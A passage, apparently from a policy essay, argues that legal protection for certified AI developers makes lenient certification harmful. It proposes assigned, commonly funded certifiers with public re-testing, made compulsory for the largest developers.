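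The legal protection makes lenient certification more harmful. If a lenient certifier approved a developer, the public would not get a reliable inspection, and people harmed by the developer's customers would also lose some of their legal claims against the developer.

The Gujarat arrangement would help here. The government would assign the certifier, a common fund would pay it, and public testers would repeat some of its work. This would be difficult to combine with voluntary membership, because a developer that could not choose its certifier might stay out. A compromise would be to make certification compulsory for the largest developers while licensing several private bodies to do it. Those bodies would still compete over methods, but developers could no longer choose the easiest certifier.
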